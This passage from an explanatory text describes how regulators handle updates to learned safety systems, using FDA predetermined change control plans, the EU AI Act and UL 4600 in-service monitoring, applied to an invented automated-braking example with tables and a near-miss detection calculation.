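A manufacturer can also agree with the regulator beforehand on the changes it may make. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the best-developed scheme. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan for these changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

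The plan has three parts. The last column applies them to a learned brake as an invented example.

| Part | What the maker specifies | Example for a learned brake |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change | Retrain the detector with more images taken by the same camera |
| Modification protocol | How to manage data, retrain, test against limits set in advance, and release the update | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, with the same limit for partly hidden people |
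| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and ways to reduce the risks | The new detector may react to shadows, so test ghost braking separately |

In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers to trace each modification to the part of the protocol that covers it. This restores some of the traceability that learned software lacks by linking tests to changes, but it does not link the software's weights to requirements.

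One maker has used a plan to update Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same overall targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. In subgroups of patients, the new version could not perform worse than the previous version by more than an agreed margin.

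If each update only has to be nearly as good as the one before, small losses can add up. With an allowed loss of one percentage point per update, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without breaking the rule. Fibresolve's fixed overall targets prevent this for the average patient, but performance for a subgroup could still decline slowly if engineers compare it only with the previous version's. A plan for a brake should therefore set fixed limits for groups such as children and wheelchair users.

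Some changes fall outside any such plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains when a modification needs a new submission. By the same logic, the brake's maker would have to return to the regulator before using it at higher speeds or letting it learn while driving.

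Few companies use the scheme. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users. The researchers suspect that unidentified barriers limit the scheme's use, so it remains promising but unproven.

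Similarly, the EU's AI Act normally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be. For cars, aircraft and machinery, the sector-specific rules would have to provide for such plans. UN Regulation No. 156 already requires car makers to check whether a software update affects a vehicle's approval, but it does not define how large a change in a network's behaviour is acceptable.

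### Monitoring in service and withdrawing permission

Even without retraining, the evidence can go out of date because the world changes. A detector trained before electric scooters became common may misjudge their riders. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends comparing inputs and outputs in service with those seen in training, but finds that practical guidance for this phase is vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. Medicine has a similar gap. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance because it is not a reportable event.

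UL 4600 ties monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to particular claims. If the brake's safety case assumes at most one false alarm per 10,000 miles and the fleet records five, engineers know which claim has failed. Different signals call for different people to act:

| Signal | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The light falls below the level in the operational design domain | Slow down, stop or hand over to a driver who has enough time | The machine's own monitor, within seconds |
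| Near misses or unfamiliar inputs rise above a set limit | Return the fleet to the previous version or restrict where it operates | A safety manager whom the company has named in advance, within hours |
| An accident contradicts a claim in the safety case | Suspend the affected use until engineers have corrected the argument and the machine | The company, or the authority if the company does not act |
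| The company withholds data about an accident | Suspend the permit | The authority |

Serious accidents are too rare to be the main signal that an update is unsafe. At Waymo's recorded rate of about one crash with a serious injury or death per 90 million miles, a fleet that drove a million miles a day would have one roughly every three months. Near misses give faster warning. Suppose, as an invented example, that this fleet normally averages ten late detections of pedestrians a day, and the company withdraws a new version on any day with 20 or more. If late detections occur independently, chance alone would trigger a withdrawal about once in 290 days. If a bad update tripled the rate, the company would have a 98% chance of catching it on the first day. If the rate rose by only half, catching it would take about eight days on average.

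The company should set these limits before release, because stopping a fleet is expensive and managers under pressure can find reasons to keep it running, as Cruise's did after the dragging. An authority can act sooner than California did if it receives the indicators directly and has the power to stop operation when they cross the agreed limits. The company should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall. That version's safety case still applies if the new weights caused the problem, but not if the roads have changed.
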